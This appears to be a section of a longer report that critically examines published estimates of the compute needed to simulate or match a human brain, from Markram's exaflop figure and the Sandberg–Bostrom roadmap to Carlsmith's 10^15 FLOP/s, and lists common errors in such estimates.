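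A stricter test would compare the simulation with recordings of the same brain, neuron by neuron, but those recordings don't exist. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. For now, researchers can check a human-scale simulation's average firing rates and broad patterns of activity, but many different networks could reproduce these.

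## Judging a published estimate of the brain's compute

Published estimates of the compute a human brain needs range from about 10^12 to 10^43 operations per second, mostly because people were answering different questions. A figure such as "an exaflop" is useful only if the reader knows what kind of neuron it assumes, whether the simulation runs in real time, and what the simulation is supposed to do.

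### Where the exaflop came from

The best-known exaflop figure comes from the Human Brain Project, a European programme that the neuroscientist Henry Markram led in its early years. In its 2010 funding proposal, the project wrote that modelling the complete human brain would take supercomputers at least a thousand times more powerful than the largest then available. Those ran at one or two petaflop/s, so the estimate comes to at least one or two exaflop/s.

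Markram (2012) wrote in *Scientific American* that a petaflop machine was fast enough to simulate a rat's 200 million neurons in cellular detail, but that a person's 89 billion would require an exaflop machine. Cellular detail meant the exact shape of each neuron's branches and its electrical properties, that is, a compartment model. The article's chart scales up from a piece of rat cortex with 10,000 neurons to 100 such pieces, then to a rodent brain 100 times larger than that, and finally to a human brain, dated 2023, that is 1,000 times the size of the rodent's.

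An exaflop divided among 89 billion neurons is about 11 million FLOP/s each. By the counts used earlier, that is enough to run only about nine Hodgkin–Huxley compartments per neuron in real time, and Markram's neurons were far more detailed. According to the Blue Brain Project's *FAQ*, written some years later, one of its model neurons requires about 20,000 differential equations, with a time step of 0.025 milliseconds. At ten operations per equation per step, 89 billion such neurons would need about 7 × 10^20 operations per simulated second. An exaflop computer running at full speed would take about 12 minutes to simulate that second.

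The exaflop was therefore not a real-time figure. Markram confirmed this in Live Science's *5 Questions for the Man Who Plans to Build a Brain*, saying that the models would learn "in slow motion, even on an exascale supercomputer". An exaflop was also the expected speed of the next generation of supercomputers. insideHPC's *How the Human Brain Project will Push Supercomputing* (2014) describes plans for a 50-petaflop machine in 2016–18, followed by exaflop machines in about 2021–22, when most suppliers expected to have them. The figure probably reflects the computer the project hoped to use more than the number of operations in a brain.

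The estimate didn't include molecular detail either. The 2010 proposal aimed to solve the technical problems of simulating the brain "down to the molecular level", but by 2012 Markram expected that even an exaflop machine couldn't simulate the whole brain in that much detail. The plan was to simulate the most active neurons in more detail than the rest. The expected benefits of molecular detail were largely medical, such as tracing the effects of a mutation or a drug from proteins up to behaviour. Markram told Live Science that no one knew how much detail a model needs for cognitive tasks.

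*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites a 2018 video in which Markram estimated that a real-time molecular simulation would need about 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s. That is 400 billion times an exaflop, so quoting Markram's exaflop figure as the compute needed to simulate a brain "down to the molecules" combines two very different claims.

The Human Brain Project changed direction in 2016 and spread the money for brain simulation more widely among neuroscience groups. The Blue Brain Project later wrote that supercomputers had improved more slowly than it had expected and were still far from powerful enough for detailed brain simulation. Exaflop machines now exist, but the human-scale run on LineShine used point neurons.

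### The 2008 roadmap, level by level

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated their figures with the same kind of multiplication as the earlier count. The table gives their inputs and published totals.

| Level | Things to update | Operations each | Updates per second | Published FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 |
| 4: spiking neurons | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 |
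| 5: ion channels and compartments | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 per millisecond | 10,000 | 10^22 |
| 6: metabolites | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 |
| 7: proteins | 10^19 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| 8: states of protein complexes | 10^20 states | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^27 |
| 9: locations of complexes | 10^21 states | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10^30 |

Level 10, which follows single molecules, comes to 10^43. There are no totals for levels 1, 2 and 11.

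Two of these totals don't match their inputs. The level 4 inputs multiply to 10^19, although 10^18 would be right for the 10^14 synapses assumed in the counts above. At level 5, the 1,000 operations cover a whole millisecond, which contains ten time steps. Multiplying by 10,000 steps per second counts those ten steps twice, and the correct total is 10^21. The double counting accounts for a factor of ten in the 100-fold gap between the roadmap's figure and the earlier, lower count for a brain with a thousand compartments per neuron. The other factor of ten comes from the roadmap's 10,000 compartments per neuron.

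The published total rises a thousandfold at level 6, which adds metabolism. Part of the increase comes from tracking 100 metabolites in every compartment. The rest comes from a tenfold rise in the number of compartments, to 10^16, which Sandberg and Bostrom don't explain. Level 5 has 10^16 state variables, so they may have carried that number over by mistake.

The more important assumption is that every concentration needs updating as often as a voltage. With ten updates per second, the rate that Farina and colleagues used for their metabolic model, the total falls from 10^25 to 10^22. With ten operations per update instead of 1,000, it falls to 10^20, and with the original 10^15 compartments it falls to 10^19, or 1% of the corrected figure for level 5. Ten operations may be too few, since some metabolic reactions are fast and need a more elaborate calculation. But the 10^25 figure clearly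 depends on updating ATP as often as a voltage, which a modeller has little reason to do.

Slower updates would not reduce the memory. At one byte each, 10^18 concentrations fill an exabyte, roughly 75 times all the memory in LineShine.

Figures this rough were good enough for Sandberg and Bostrom because they were using them to predict dates. They called the inputs "quite debatable" and pointed out that another factor of ten would delay the predicted date by only about five years. A tenfold error matters much more to someone choosing a computer today.

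### Carlsmith's 10^15

Carlsmith, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can. After consulting more than 30 experts, Carlsmith found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough. Carlsmith gave a probability of under 10% that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required.

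The range is based on the number of spikes that reach synapses. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals per second. At 1 to 100 operations per arrival, that gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that average. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Peter Lennie that even 1.8 spikes per second from each neuron in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

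Estimates of the compute needed to determine when each neuron fires span a similar range. For 10^11 neurons, a very simple threshold function calculated every 10 milliseconds needs 10^13 FLOP/s, and a single-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 10^17. Izhikevich's two-variable neuron model, which Carlsmith considers a decent default, needs about 10^15. For learning, Carlsmith adds another 1 to 100 operations per arriving spike.

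On this approach, a process inside a cell matters only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets those signals right can summarise everything else or leave it out. Mitochondria at the calyx of Held would matter by this standard, but changing the synapse's recovery time in the model would account for their effect without adding compute. Carlsmith also expects slow, rare or spatially imprecise processes to need less compute. Gene transcription, for example, takes minutes even when rapid.

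The experts disagreed about how much a model can leave out. Anthony Zador thought integrate-and-fire neurons, or something like them, were adequate, and that slow or widespread signals would add little computation. Two others made an evolutionary argument, that the first neurons probably did something simple and that human neurons don't look very different from those of simple animals. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers, could not easily think of a computation for which a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron would be more useful than a simpler unit.

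Stephen Larson, who works on a simulation of the worm *C. elegans*, preferred to plan around the most conservative estimate until we know which simplifications are possible. He said that no model had yet captured even half of the biological behaviour of the worm's nervous system, which has only 302 neurons. Erik De Schutter objected that many common simplifications are habits without a solid scientific basis. Konrad Kording suggested that learning might adjust ion channels as well as synapses, and a neuron has far more channels than synapses. Eric Jonas was unconvinced by arguments that a neuron can store only a limited amount of information internally.

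Eve Marder's objection applies most directly to organelles. Marder said that researchers separate fast processes from slow ones partly because their experiments and computers require it, but that the two interact in a living neuron. If so, a slow process may still take little compute to include, but that is not a reason to leave it out.

These are mostly judgements about what future research will find, and Carlsmith acknowledges that the choice of interviewees may have favoured low estimates. The one rough number for the chemistry comes from a 2014 paper by Upinder Bhalla, which Carlsmith cites and which suggests about a million chemical "computations" per second in each neuron. For 10^11 neurons that makes 10^17 per second, the top of Carlsmith's range, although each chemical computation might take many FLOPs to simulate.

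The strongest evidence for a higher figure was the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and colleagues trained to copy a single cortical cell. Carlsmith calculated that running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Spieler and colleagues have since copied the same cell with a smaller model. Running that model for every neuron would take only about 10^18 FLOP/s, which is still ten times the top of Carlsmith's range.

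### Matching a brain or copying one

The roadmap's 10^18 for spiking neurons and Carlsmith's 10^15 describe similar neurons. Much of the difference arises because Sandberg and Bostrom update every connection 1,000 times per second, while Carlsmith counts work at a synapse only when a spike arrives. The gap between 10^15 and 10^25 arises instead because Carlsmith estimates the compute needed to match what a brain can do, while the roadmap's higher levels reproduce the brain's internal processes.

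A circuit in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters shows how much these targets can differ. Its roughly 30 neurons produce rhythms that control the stomach's muscles. Carlsmith suggests that if only the rhythm matters, a program might generate it without simulating neurons. But Marder, who studies this circuit, said that the biological machinery also lets the circuit switch smoothly between modes of operation, and that most models cannot reproduce this. A copy of the circuit would have to include whatever makes those transitions work.

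Copying one particular crab's circuit is harder still. In simulations of part of this circuit, very different combinations of synaptic strengths and neuron properties produced almost the same rhythm. A program that only has to produce the rhythm could use any of them. But to predict how one animal's circuit responds to a drug or a change in temperature, a modeller would need to know which combination that animal has.

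Mitochondria matter mainly when the aim is to reproduce a particular brain rather than to perform the tasks a brain can do. A program can add numbers or translate a sentence without anything resembling an ATP supply. The supply might affect the result if the aim is to reproduce how a particular person learns over a month, or how their brain copes with hours of heavy activity. It would also matter for performing tasks only if the cell's chemistry did some useful computation that a program could not do another way with less compute.

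Landauer's principle gives another reason to distinguish the compute needed to simulate a brain from the compute the brain performs. The principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. Carlsmith cites a calculation by Sandberg that a brain running on 20 watts could perform at most about 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The roadmap's figure for metabolites, 10^25, is about a thousand times higher. If the limit holds, most of those operations come from describing the brain's chemistry on a computer and are not operations the brain performs. Carlsmith similarly notes that a hurricane can't do what a supercomputer does, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict the hurricane.

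### Forecasts and digital minds

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil used estimates of the brain's compute to predict when affordable computers would match it. Carlsmith produced his figures for a later investigation by Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, into the compute needed to train an AI system. Training takes far more compute than running the finished system. One image classifier that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10^10 operations per image but took about 10^19 to train. If a forecast scales training compute up from the brain's FLOP/s, a brain estimate that is ten times too high will make the training estimate at least several times too high.

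Adding mitochondria to a brain simulation would hardly change such a forecast, because an AI system only has to do the tasks. AI systems already do many kinds of task on Carlsmith's list, including competition mathematics and programming, without simulating cells.

Forecasts of whole brain emulation are more sensitive to detail. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when a million dollars would buy enough computing power, using both the trend in supercomputers and the slower trend in ordinary computers. Raising the level of detail from ion channels to metabolites moved the date from 2033 to 2044 on the first trend and from 2068 to 2087 on the second. In the earlier count, however, mitochondria updated ten times per second added only 19% to the compute for a simulation with five-compartment neurons, which would be a delay of three to six months on the same trends.

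The result is similar for Schons's recent estimate that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need 20,000 GPUs. Adding mitochondria with 20 slow variables each would take about 200 more GPUs, whereas giving every neuron a thousand compartments would raise the total to more than 200,000.

The choice of estimate also determines how many digital minds a computer could run. An exaflop machine could run 1,000 minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each, or one at 10^18. At 10^22, it would need almost three hours to simulate one second of one mind. But Carlsmith's 10^15 is an estimate of the compute needed to perform tasks, and it explicitly leaves out consciousness, moral status and personal identity. Dividing a machine's speed by 10^15 therefore gives the number of minds it could run only if performing those tasks is enough to make a mind.

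The Blue Brain Project says that nobody knows what consciousness requires. It considers a simulation of consciousness unlikely for decades or even centuries if every atomic interaction matters. If the basic interactions between neurons are enough, a simulation might show something that looks like consciousness much sooner, though the project adds that simulating consciousness would not be the same as having it. The choice of what to simulate could change the compute estimate by a factor of billions, while adding a few slow variables for each mitochondrion would barely change it.

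### Common errors

Unit mistakes are the easiest to find, because the reader only has to redo the multiplication. An appendix to the roadmap contains another estimate of about one exaflop, but this one results from a unit mistake. It multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10^4 compartments each and 1,200 FLOP/s per compartment to get 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. But Izhikevich's figure is 1,200 operations per millisecond, so the total should be 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The memory figure beside it is wrong too. Fourteen bytes per compartment come to about 10^17 bits, but the published figure is about 10^28, which is what multiplying by the number of neurons twice would give.

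Estimates can also change when later reports repeat them. Sandberg and Bostrom list an estimate by Paul Thagard, based on the number of proteins in the brain, as 10^23 FLOP/s. Carlsmith lists the same estimate as 10^21 calculations per second. Their figures for another estimate, based on microtubules (part of the cell's internal skeleton), differ by a factor of ten million. It is worth finding the original estimate before relying on either version.

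Estimates often use a computer's peak speed in place of its sustained speed. Sandberg and Bostrom give the speed of the Roadrunner supercomputer as 1.7 petaflop/s in one place and 1.026 in another. The first is apparently its peak, and the second is its result on the Linpack test. Brain simulations can fall much further below peak speed, as the 1% efficiency on LineShine showed. When an article compares a brain estimate with a computer's advertised speed, a measured speed on a similar simulation would be a better comparison. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication never slow the computer, so his figures can't show which machine would be fast enough.

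Two machines with the same FLOP/s may also be calculating at different precision. The main supercomputer ranking uses 64-bit numbers, while makers of AI chips usually advertise speeds for 16 bits or fewer. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits would be enough for signals at synapses. The same report gives about 10^14 FLOP/s for Nvidia's V100 chip, which it reaches only with 16-bit arithmetic, and 4 × 10^17 for the supercomputer Fugaku. By those figures, Fugaku equals 4,000 V100s. In 64-bit arithmetic the V100 is less than a tenth as fast, so matching Fugaku would take more than 50,000 of them.

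To check whether an estimate has left out synapses, a reader can divide the total by the number of neurons. A single Hodgkin–Huxley compartment uses about 1.2 million FLOP/s, so a result near that figure leaves almost nothing for synapses. Such a result may be fine if synapses are event-driven, but it is far too low if the program updates them every 0.1 milliseconds.

A missing slowdown factor has a similar effect. For the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku, leaving it out would make the estimate too low by a factor of 32. An estimate based on a finished run should give both the sustained speed and the slowdown factor. If an article only says that a computer "can simulate" a brain, the reader can't tell whether one second of brain activity took a second or a day to simulate.

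Plasticity is easy to leave out without saying so, because a network with fixed synapses still produces realistic-looking spikes. A reader can check whether the estimate includes separate operations for learning at each synapse, and how often the simulation runs them. Updating 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even with one operation per update. An estimate well below that must be based on the assumption that synapses need updating only when spikes arrive, or that they don't learn.
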